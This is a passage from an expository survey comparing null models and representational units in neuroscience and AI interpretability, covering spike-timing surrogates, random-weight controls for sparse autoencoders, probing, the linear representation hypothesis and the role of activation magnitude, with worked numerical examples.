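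They built a new detector that aligned stretches of a recording by when inputs began, and this one could find the inserted patterns. In a real 190-second recording from a cat, it found stronger repeats than in 50 interval-shuffled versions (p < 0.01). Mokeichev and colleagues had found no significant difference in a cat recording of the same length from the same earlier experiments. Both groups used interval shuffling, so the choice of detector can change the result even when the null model stays the same.

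The positive result still rests on very few recordings. Besides the cat, Ikegaya and colleagues reported one cell in a living mouse that passed the new test. Its repeats stood out much more clearly when they held the cell's voltage near −90 millivolts, where small inputs are easier to see. This may partly explain why the rat recordings showed none. They had adjusted the new detector until it found patterns inserted into a shuffled version of a cat recording like the one they then tested. That tuning doesn't guarantee a positive result on the real trace, but fresh recordings would have been more convincing. They concluded that the dispute needed experiments that disrupt, change or evoke the repeats.

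### When shuffling loses spikes

A null model can also destroy something its designers meant to keep. Stella, Bouss and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations*, found this fault in uniform dithering, a widely used method that moves each spike by a random amount, typically up to 15 to 25 milliseconds. This should remove precise timing and preserve slower changes in rate. Many pattern searches divide time into bins of a few milliseconds and count at most one spike per bin. Real cells tend to space out their spikes, partly because they can't fire again immediately, but dithering can push two spikes into one bin, where the search counts them as one. If each cell loses 5% of its spikes this way, chance patterns of four spikes become about 19% rarer, which makes the patterns in the real data look more significant than they are.

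Stella and colleagues compared five alternatives and preferred shifting a cell's entire spike train on each trial by one random amount. This keeps every interval within the train and changes only its timing relative to other cells. They still found several highly significant patterns in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching and grasping. Baker and Lemon had found no excess of patterns in similar areas, but they recorded at most nine cells at once and could easily have missed a rare pattern among particular cells. Stella and colleagues designed their analysis for a hundred or more. On the best current evidence, motor cortex may contain some precise patterns, but most of the repeats that a simple search finds there are probably due to chance.

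### Can a random transformer look interpretable?

Interpretability researchers can build a null model by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In one version, each random weight matrix had the same mean and variance as the original. They then fitted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to both the trained and the random models.

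They scored the latents with a common automated method. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and briefly describes what they have in common. A second model then uses this description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activate the latent. The score is the probability that the second model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues then gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the vectors no longer identified the words. Scores fell almost to chance. The random transformers had therefore kept something about the text that this control destroyed, probably mainly the identity of each word, since a latent that is active only on the word "river" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything.

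Heap and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token i. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy H of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. High entropy alone isn't enough to show real structure, because the control also had high entropy. But a latent that responds to many tokens and still has an accurate description is harder to explain as a copy of the input.

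The scores also don't always overlap. Random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Their result shows that a high average score can't establish that an SAE has found learned features, but individual latents in a trained model may still represent them.

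### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 of them to make each data point. They then trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents, and checked how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones.

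When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Rare features contribute little to reconstruction, so an SAE can reconstruct the data well without recovering them. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences at the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used.

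When every feature was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. One of the other designs explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The features in this test were independent, unlike real ones, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well even when most of its directions are wrong.

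Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with three versions whose training was restricted. The first froze the latents' directions at their random starting values. The second let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The third froze the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder.

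According to the paper's summary, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs; 0.69 against 0.72 for probing; and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing test picks the single latent that best indicates a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures its accuracy. Causal editing tries to change one fact about a subject without changing others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The table gives results for one SAE design with 160 active latents.

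| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two close results in the summary come from different versions of the SAE. The probing score of 0.69 is from the version with fixed directions, which did much worse at editing, and the editing score of 0.73 is from the version whose directions could move a little, which did worse at probing. Across all the models and layers tested at this sparsity, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

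### How close do random directions come?

To judge how random these restricted SAEs are, it helps to know how similar random directions are in the first place. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Take two random directions and turn the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then just the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of its 2,304 coordinates sum to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/2304. The cosine therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of

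1/√2304 = 1/48 ≈ 0.021

About 95% of pairs of random directions have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04, which puts them within about 2.4 degrees of a right angle. The SAEs had 73,728 latents. The largest of that many draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation here is about 0.021, so the best match to a given direction among 73,728 random ones has a cosine of about 4.3 × 0.021 ≈ 0.09, which is an angle of about 85 degrees.

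Near-orthogonality is weak evidence that training has kept two features separate. For example, a model's directions for French text and for the past tense might have a cosine of 0.02, but two directions chosen at random would usually be just as close to perpendicular. A cosine of 0.3 would be far more informative, since it is 14 standard deviations from zero, the average for random directions.

But that figure assumes all directions are equally likely, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If they varied evenly within only 100 dimensions, the cosines between random directions in that space would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a cosine of 0.3 would be only three standard deviations from zero. Korznikov and colleagues saw a related effect when they fixed an SAE's directions. The SAE explained 43% of the variance with directions drawn evenly from the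 whole space, and 57% with random directions drawn to match the spread of real activations.

The calculation also shows a weakness in Korznikov and colleagues' most successful restricted version. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a perpendicular component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, far above the 0.09 expected from the best of the random directions. They put the chance of any latent being able to match a given feature exactly at below 1 in 10³¹⁵, but a latent can respond to a feature without matching it exactly. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, a latent could still reach a cosine of about 0.3, and the scores for probing and editing fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

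The version with fixed directions is therefore a cleaner null model for testing the claim that an SAE learns the right directions. Fully trained SAEs clearly outperformed it on editing but not on probing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that large dictionaries inflate probing scores, because some of their tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the restricted versions alongside it.

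### The case for null models and stated uncertainty

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places tested. At a threshold of 5%, 10,000 tests on pure noise give about 500 positive results.

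*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the same discipline that such failures brought to neuroscience. On this view, an explanation of a network is an estimate from limited data. Researchers should say exactly what they are estimating, state how uncertain it is, and compare it with what their method finds in a suitable null model. The paper proposes a simple test. Apply the method to the real network and to B randomized ones, and count the number k of randomized networks that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value, the probability of so high a score if the null model were true, is then at most about

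p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

If none of 20 randomized networks does as well as the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomized versions of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since random layers can also pass on what the words themselves reveal.

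A null model can also strengthen a positive finding. Linear probes on Pythia-160m predicted the coordinates of places from their names, and explained about 45% of the variation using the token embeddings alone. Passing these embeddings through random layers reduced the figure to about 38%. By the final layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the random layers, which is good evidence that training had added to the geographical information available to a linear probe.

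The right null model depends on the claim. This test kept the learned embeddings because the researchers wanted to know what the later layers added. Another null model applies the same random rotation to every activation vector. The rotation mixes the activations of individual neurons but preserves all lengths and angles, so an unrestricted linear probe could do just as well afterwards. This comparison is therefore useful for testing claims about individual neurons, but not the claim that a property is linearly decodable.

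*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that these checks take little compute, since many need no retraining and 20 randomized networks can be enough. That is reasonable for probes, but for SAEs, researchers would have to train a new one on each randomized network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each of their SAEs, so 20 would take about 240 hours, and SAEs for larger models would take longer.

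Even after a finding has beaten every null model, other explanations may fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Each part still produces the correct output when the other is switched off, so A alone, B alone and the two together all explain the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly. But if an analyst sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation using only B predicts 0. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until such an experiment has ruled some out. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will do so.

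## Is the unit a single neuron or a direction across many?

Even a pattern that passes every test against chance can be divided up in more than one way. A change in ten cells' firing could be ten separate signals or one signal spread over all ten. The older view in neuroscience treats the single cell as the unit. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the physiologist Horace Barlow set out a neuron doctrine for perception as five "dogmas". One is that interactions between individual cells are the right level for explaining behaviour. Another is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as fully as it can with the fewest active neurons. According to *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Barlow thought that a perception came from a small number of active cells in a huge and mostly silent population. Each would respond to its own "trigger feature", even when the viewing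 conditions changed. The doctrine doesn't require one cell per perception, but it implies that an experimenter can learn what each cell means by studying that cell alone.

### The population vector

Cells in the motor cortex are harder to describe this way. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded them in monkeys that reached in different directions. Each cell fired most for a preferred direction and gradually less as the reach turned away from it, roughly following a cosine curve:

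rᵢ = b + k cos(θ − θᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the cell's firing rate, θ the direction of the reach and θᵢ the cell's preferred direction. The average rate is b, and k is how far the rate rises above it. A single rate is ambiguous, because a reach 60 degrees to the left of the preferred direction gives the same rate as one 60 degrees to the right. Georgopoulos and colleagues resolved this by combining the cells into a population vector:

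P = Σ (rᵢ − b) cᵢ

Each cᵢ is an arrow of length one that points in the cell's preferred direction. Suppose three cells each have an average rate of 20 spikes per second and k = 10, and the monkey reaches at 60 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Rate | Difference from average | Contribution to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 25 | 5 | (5, 0) |
| 120° | 25 | 5 | (−2.5, 4.3) |
| 240° | 10 | −10 | (5, 8.7) |

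The contributions add up to (7.5, 13), which points at 60 degrees, although none of the cells has that preferred direction. The cell that fires least makes the largest contribution.

The formula works here because the preferred directions are evenly spaced. If the third cell preferred 180 degrees instead of 240, it would fire at 15 and contribute (5, 0), and the population vector would point to 30 degrees. The rates would still determine the reach exactly, but recovering it would take different weights. A cell's preferred direction describes how the movement affects its firing, and it isn't always the best weight for that cell in a readout.

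### Mixed selectivity

The population vector still gives each cell its own label, but many cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and memory, have no simple label. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys doing a memory task. They found cells that responded to different combinations of the task's aspects, such as which picture the monkey had seen and what it had to do next. The researchers could still decode an aspect from the population after removing individual cells' selectivity for it.

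This disorder can be useful if the mixing is nonlinear. Suppose a and b are two aspects of a task, each 0 or 1. One cell's response is a, another's is b, and a later cell applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the two. There are 16 ways to sort the four possible conditions into two groups, and the later cell can manage 14 of them. The other two depend on whether a and b match, the same problem that defeats a linear probe. Adding a cell that responds to a + b doesn't help, because that response is already a weighted sum of the others. But with a cell that responds only when both are 1, whose response is ab, the sum

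a + b − 2ab

is 1 when the aspects differ and 0 when they match, and all 16 groupings become possible. The review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains this in terms of dimensionality, the number of coordinates needed to specify every response pattern. The nonlinear cell adds a dimension, and the number of groupings a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

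Rigotti and colleagues also found that dimensionality dropped when the monkeys made mistakes. This is some evidence that the monkeys depended on the mixing, though a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the drop.

Mixed selectivity and superposition solve different problems, though researchers often compare them. Superposition mixes features linearly to save dimensions, while nonlinear mixed selectivity adds dimensions. A cell whose response is the sum of features a and b would be a linear mixture, but *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* notes that recordings have seldom shown purely linear mixing. Choosing a new direction can undo a linear mixture but not a nonlinear one. An analyst could keep the description linear by counting "both a and b" as a separate feature, so whether a mixture is linear depends partly on the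 list of features.

### The encoding axis and the choice axis

An experimenter who allows any weighted combination of cells has many directions to choose from. The encoding axis is the direction along which activity best separates the stimuli, and the choice axis is the direction that best predicts the animal's choices. Correlated noise can make these two axes differ.

Suppose a change of stimulus raises one cell's average spike count by 4 and doesn't affect a second cell. Each cell has private noise with a variance of 1, and a shared fluctuation with a variance of 8 moves both counts up and down together. If the noise is normally distributed and the stimuli are equally likely, the first cell's count is enough to identify the stimulus on 75% of trials. Subtracting the second cell's count removes the shared fluctuation and raises accuracy to 92%. The best weights, 9 and −8, do slightly better.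 An animal that decided from the first cell alone would have a choice axis of (1, 0), about 42 degrees from the encoding axis of (9, −8). The second cell's count would still correlate with the animal's choices because of the shared noise, so the experimenter has to estimate both cells' weights together.

In *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* (2020), Zhao, Yates and colleagues found that the stimulus and choice axes differed in this motion area of monkey cortex. The population carried the direction of motion mainly along one axis, but much of the activity related to the monkeys' choices was perpendicular to it. That activity would have lain along the same axis if the monkeys had read the motion signal optimally. The timing of the perpendicular activity suggested that it was feedback from later areas, so part of the choice axis may have reflected a decision the monkey was already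 forming.

### Why interpretability turned to directions

Research on artificial networks also began with single units. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random directions, and Mu and Andreas showed in 2020 that a substantial fraction of neurons respond to unrelated concepts.

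Meanwhile, word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, had made directions look promising. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors for "king" and "queen" differed in nearly the same way as those for "man" and "woman", which suggested that one direction represented gender. The pattern was less general than it first seemed. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one set of embeddings completed 75% of analogies correctly on an early test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

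Directions also suit the way a network computes, because a neuron can read any direction with a single weighted sum. This and the lack of special axes in the residual stream gave researchers good reasons to look beyond neurons, but neither showed that the directions they found would be the right ones.

### A test in networks and brains

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used the same measure to compare neurons and directions in an image network and in brains. They took the five images that most strongly activated a unit and used a second image network to score how similar the images were to one another. The scores agreed moderately well with human judgements about neurons in early layers, so the researchers concentrated on an early layer of the first network, which had 256 neurons.

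To find directions, they used K-means, an algorithm that sorts activation vectors into clusters and gives each cluster a centre. The clusters scored higher than both the neurons and the directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Adding neurons together was much less successful. Most pairs were less interpretable than the better of the two neurons alone, and the neurons that were clearest alone had the least to gain.

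The results in monkeys were similar. Clusters from 449 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, an area for recognizing objects, included groups for faces, round objects and keyboard keys. Klindt and colleagues also reanalysed 159 neurons from a face area. The original study had concluded that individual neurons encoded separate, interpretable properties of faces, but the clusters matched such properties better than the neurons did. In brain scans of eight people, clusters carried over from person to person better than single measurement points. Each of those points pools the activity of many neurons, though, so the scans can't show whether a neuron or a direction is the better unit.

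The comparison gives the clusters an advantage in one respect, because k-means groups similar activation vectors, which tend to come from similar images, whereas the neurons are unselected. Klindt and colleagues repeated the test on an untrained network and found that the clusters were already easier to interpret than the neurons, so this difference alone is not evidence of learned superposition. Training did change what the units responded to, from simple properties such as colour towards categories such as cats and trucks, which is evidence of learning. In some of the analyses, a cluster's activity depended on the distance from its centre, so the cluster corresponded to a region of activation space rather than a direction. The test also measured only how coherent the units look to an observer, not whether the network uses them.

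Some of the same researchers then asked, in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025), whether superposition hides similarities between networks. They calculated that if one network has a neuron for each feature and another mixes three uncorrelated features equally in each neuron, the best correlation between their neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both represent the same features. They also trained pairs of small networks, with different random starting weights, to store up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even for features that both networks had learned, almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

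Replacing the neurons with SAE latents made the two networks look much more alike when they had 16 or 32 neurons. With 8 neurons the similarity fell, probably because the two networks had learned few of the same features. In larger image networks, latents increased the similarity between deep layers and predicted human brain responses better than neurons did. Having more latents than neurons could raise the similarity by itself, so for the small networks Longon and colleagues also tried untrained SAEs of the same size.

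In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) have since tried to turn this work into a general procedure. Theory suggests that a network trained to classify recovers the underlying features up to a linear mixture. Under certain conditions, sparse coding can then separate those features, and behavioural tests can check whether people recognize the result. The behavioural testing remains unsettled. In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) write that the field has no rigorous measure for comparing SAEs with the alternatives, and they propose an automated task in which a model of human perception must pick the odd image out.

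### Evidence that neuron axes matter

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that neurons in separately trained networks match better than chance, across different architectures and training data. If only directions mattered, each network's axes could be oriented in any way, and the neurons would match only by chance. The paper tested this by pairing neurons across networks and then gradually rotating one network's axes, which affects the match only if the original axes had something in common.

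Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended this to brains. They found axes that were consistent across individuals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also found that these axes kept the number of active neurons low and reduced the wiring needed to connect to later cells. These results are compatible with Khosla's study with Longon, because neurons can line up across networks more often than chance predicts and still mix several features each.

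Biology may give single-neuron axes more meaning than they have in most artificial networks. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological constraints can shape the algorithm a brain learns and the tuning of its cells, so the tuning reveals the algorithm. Its examples include prefrontal cells tuned to abstract variables, such as progress through a task. In a language model, this argument applies better to MLP neurons, where a nonlinear function acts on each axis, than to the residual stream.

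### Strong, weak and causal claims

Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish three main forms of the hypothesis, which need different evidence.

| Form | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Networks represent every feature they use as a direction | One feature that a network uses but represents in another way |
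| Weak | Networks represent some features as directions | Showing that no feature is a direction |
| Causal | Changing a concept shifts activations in a shared way that a linear probe can measure and a steering vector can reproduce | A concept for which the shifts differ, the probe fails or steering doesn't change it |

The weak form is almost impossible to refute. One good example establishes it for a given network, and if a feature turns out not to be linear, defenders of the weak form can say they didn't mean that feature. But the weak form gives little support to a researcher who wants to use a linear method on a new feature.

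The causal form comes from Park and colleagues (2024), who compared pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". They proved that the different parts of the claim fit together if the angles between vectors are measured in a suitable way. The proof covers only the model's last layer, just before activations become predictions, but in experiments the clearest linear structure tends to appear in middle layers. Pairs are also hard to construct for a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite.

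Lee and colleagues propose narrower claims that name the model, layer, feature and data. They also separate the formation of a representation from its use. For formation, a feature y is linear if there are weights W and offsets b such that

E[ℓ(Wh + b, y)] ≤ ε

Here h is the activation vector, ℓ measures the error, and E is the average over the chosen data. The claim is false if even the best linear readout has an average error above the tolerance ε, which the researcher should fix in advance. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher also has to change the representation and see whether the output changes as predicted.

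### Black and white, or mine and yours

A network trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello shows why a claim about representation has to specify the feature. Its training data contained only lists of moves. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations much better than linear ones, which suggested a nonlinear representation. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes for a different feature.

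| What the linear probe had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black and white stones | 62–75% |
| The current player's stones and the opponent's | 99% |

"Black or white" and "mine or yours" are two descriptions of the same board. Players take turns, so a black stone is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A direction that separates mine from yours therefore classifies the colours correctly when black is to move and gets them backwards when white is to move. A probe for colour would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which is another matching problem. If the researchers had tested only positions with black to move, the two probes would have done equally well.

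Ownership is useful for predicting legal moves, because they depend on which stones belong to the player whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions by shifting activations along the directions for mine and yours, so the evidence for this description doesn't come only from the probes. The poor result for colour was correct about colour, but it didn't show that the network's representation of the board as a whole was nonlinear.

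### Weekdays on a circle

Some counterexamples to the strong form are harder to remove by renaming the feature. In *Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that the days of the week and the months of the year each lie in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B.

Suppose the circle has a radius of one and Monday is at (1, 0). Each day is 51.4 degrees further around, which puts Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same step to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22). This point is outside the circle, at an angle between Wednesday's and Thursday's, so the step moves the day backwards. "One day later" is a rotation here, so no single steering vector can produce it for every day.

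A linear probe would still identify each day. For example, the projections onto Monday's direction are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. The circle therefore counts as linear under Lee and colleagues' formula, although they list it as a counterexample to the strong form. It is a counterexample only if the feature is the position in the week rather than a particular day.

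Numbers can have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models represent the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. A simplified version is

h(n) = n u + cos(2πn/10) v + sin(2πn/10) w

where u, v and w are fixed directions. The size of the number grows along u, while its last digit goes round the circle formed by v and w. Numbers such as 13 and 23 have the same position on the circle but different heights.

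Chris Olah, who helped develop the ideas of features and superposition, argued in 2024 that a linear representation can have more than one dimension. On this view, circles and spirals are low-dimensional sets of directions. The spiral supports this view fairly well, since its activation vector is a weighted sum of three fixed directions, although two of the weights are nonlinear functions of n. But the view also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because any set of activations lies in some space of directions, even if that is the whole activation space. A claim about multidimensional features therefore needs a limit on how many dimensions each feature may have.

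It also matters whether the network uses the dimensions together. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that the models used them as units for questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Splitting a circle into two separate features would keep all the information but hide the rotation. Some other shapes, such as the onion-like layers that Csordás and colleagues found in a small recurrent network, are harder to reduce to a few directions.

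### Writing and reading can use different directions

Even an ordinary one-dimensional feature may have two directions. One is the vector that the network adds to the activations when the feature is present, and the other is the vector of weights that a later component uses to measure it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these separately:

h = Σ zⱼ aⱼ

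ẑᵢ = bᵢ · h = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ), summed over j ≠ i

Each zⱼ is the strength of a feature, aⱼ is its writing vector and bⱼ is its reading vector. The reading ẑᵢ is accurate if bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1 and interference from the other features is close to 0. These conditions don't require aᵢ and bᵢ to point in the same direction.

Garg and colleagues prove that they can be almost perpendicular. Their construction starts with nearly perpendicular vectors and adds one large shared vector to every writing vector and a different one to every reading vector. A small version with two features is

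| Feature | Writing vector | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

If the features have strengths 2 and 5, the activation vector is (2, 5, 21, 0), and the reading vectors recover 2 and 5 exactly. But each feature's writing vector is nearly perpendicular to its reading vector, with a cosine of 0.1 (about 84 degrees). The two writing vectors have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, so an analyst comparing them might mistake two independent features for near-duplicates.

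Using the wrong vector can ruin an experiment. Adding feature 1's writing vector to the activations raises the reading for feature 1 by 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged. Adding its reading vector instead raises the two readings by 10 and 9, so steering with a good probe's weights would change both features almost equally. Using the writing vectors to read the features is just as bad, because projecting the activation vector onto them gives 65 and 68 when the actual strengths are 2 and 5.

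The oddity depends on long vectors. If a reading is exact, aᵢ · bᵢ = 1, so the cosine between the two vectors is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. Both lengths in the example are √10, which gives 0.1. Garg and colleagues prove that if no writing or reading vector is longer than γ and the error is below ε, the cosine is at least

(1 − ε)/γ²

If the vectors have length at most 1 and the error is 0.1, the angle between a feature's two vectors is at most about 26 degrees. As the error goes to zero, those two vectors become identical, and the vectors of different features become perpendicular.

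Their storage theorem also shows that being able to write features linearly is a weaker requirement than being able to read them linearly. Suppose at most k of m features are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k, but a linear decoder needs a number roughly proportional to k². In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition remains possible even when features must be read linearly.

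These results show what is possible but don't measure how far apart the vectors are in any trained model. The earlier two-cell example had a mild version of this gap, since the stimulus changed activity along (1, 0) and the best readout used (9, −8). In an SAE, the decoder's columns correspond to writing vectors and the encoder's rows to reading vectors. Training usually fixes the columns at length one but leaves the rows' lengths free, so the bound doesn't apply automatically. A researcher who reports "the direction" of a latent has to say whether it is the decoder column or the encoder row.

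## Does magnitude carry information of its own?

A direction has length one by definition, so the claim that features are directions doesn't specify what it means for activity to extend further along one. The length might carry additional information, or later stages might not use it. Some cells in the touch cortex carry two kinds of information at once, in two properties of the same spikes.

### Strength and frequency in one spike train

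Harvey and colleagues (2013), in *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex*, recorded 211 neurons in the touch cortex of awake monkeys while a probe vibrated against a fingertip at 50 to 800 Hz. Firing rates rose with the vibration's strength but hardly depended on its frequency; only 3% of the neurons changed their rate significantly with the frequency of a pure vibration. Frequency instead affected when neurons fired. About half tended to fire at a particular point in the vibration's cycle, and a few still did so at 800 Hz, where a cycle lasts 1.25 milliseconds.

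Rate and timing can vary separately because a cell doesn't have to fire in every cycle. At 200 Hz, a cycle lasts 5 milliseconds. A cell that fires in a quarter of the cycles produces 50 spikes per second, and one that fires in half of them produces 100, but in both cases the intervals between spikes are multiples of 5 milliseconds. At 400 Hz, the intervals would be multiples of 2.5 milliseconds. A readout could therefore get the strength from the rate and the frequency from the intervals. Sending two messages over one channel like this is called multiplexing.

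Harvey and colleagues also asked eight people to rate how different the two complex vibrations in a pair felt, and tried to predict the ratings from the responses of the monkeys' neurons. Differences in spike counts explained 41% of the variation in the ratings. Differences in the distribution of intervals between spikes, which reflects both rate and timing, explained 67%. Artificial spike trains with the same slow changes in rate but random precise timing predicted the ratings no better than the counts did.

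This is good evidence that timing carries information relevant to perception, but the neurons and the ratings came from different species. Harvey and colleagues write that a more conclusive test would relate trial-to-trial changes in timing to the animal's own perception. The division between what rate and timing encode also does not hold at every frequency. Below about 50 Hz, the range that Luna and colleagues studied, firing rates predict judgements of frequency better than timing does.

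### The norm and the coefficient

In a language model, magnitude can mean the norm of the whole activation vector or the coefficient on one direction. For a simple projection, the two are related by

c = ‖h‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the activation vector h and the direction. The coefficient c can grow because the whole vector gets longer or because the vector turns towards the direction, and normalization treats these cases differently. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, distinguish LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean first, from RMSNorm, which doesn't. The table applies RMSNorm, which divides by the square root of the entries' mean square, to three small vectors, leaving out the learned constants.

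| Vector | Norm | Coefficient on the first axis | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | (0.85, 1.13) |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 6 | (0.85, 1.13) |
| (6, 4) | 7.2 | 6 | (1.18, 0.78) |

The coefficient is twice as large in the second and third rows as in the first, but the next component's input changes only in the third. In that row, the input's first entry rises by 39% instead of 100%, and its second entry falls by 31% even though its value before scaling is the same. Baroni and colleagues point out that this shared scale lets each component affect almost every later one.

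Normalization applies only to the copy that a component receives, so the norm still affects how far each later addition turns the vector in the residual stream. Suppose the vector has a norm of 20 and the next component adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The sum points about 14 degrees away from the original. If the norm were 15 or 25, the component would produce the same output, but the turn would be about 18 or 11 degrees, respectively.

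Baroni and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 needs this arrangement by replacing its normalization layers one at a time. Each replacement divided by a fixed number instead of the vector's own standard deviation. They briefly trained the model after each change. On filtered test text, the final models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with normalization. But the extra training pushed the standard deviations of different tokens towards the same value, so the result doesn't show that the models would work with any norm. On unfiltered text, the largest model's average loss reached 130, apparently because of very few sequences.

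### Scaling against turning

To compare the importance of direction and norm, a researcher can disturb each separately and see which does more harm. The disturbances have to be equally large for the comparison to be fair. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved activation vectors the same distance δ in two ways. Scaling multiplies the vector by a number:

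h′ = αh, with α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

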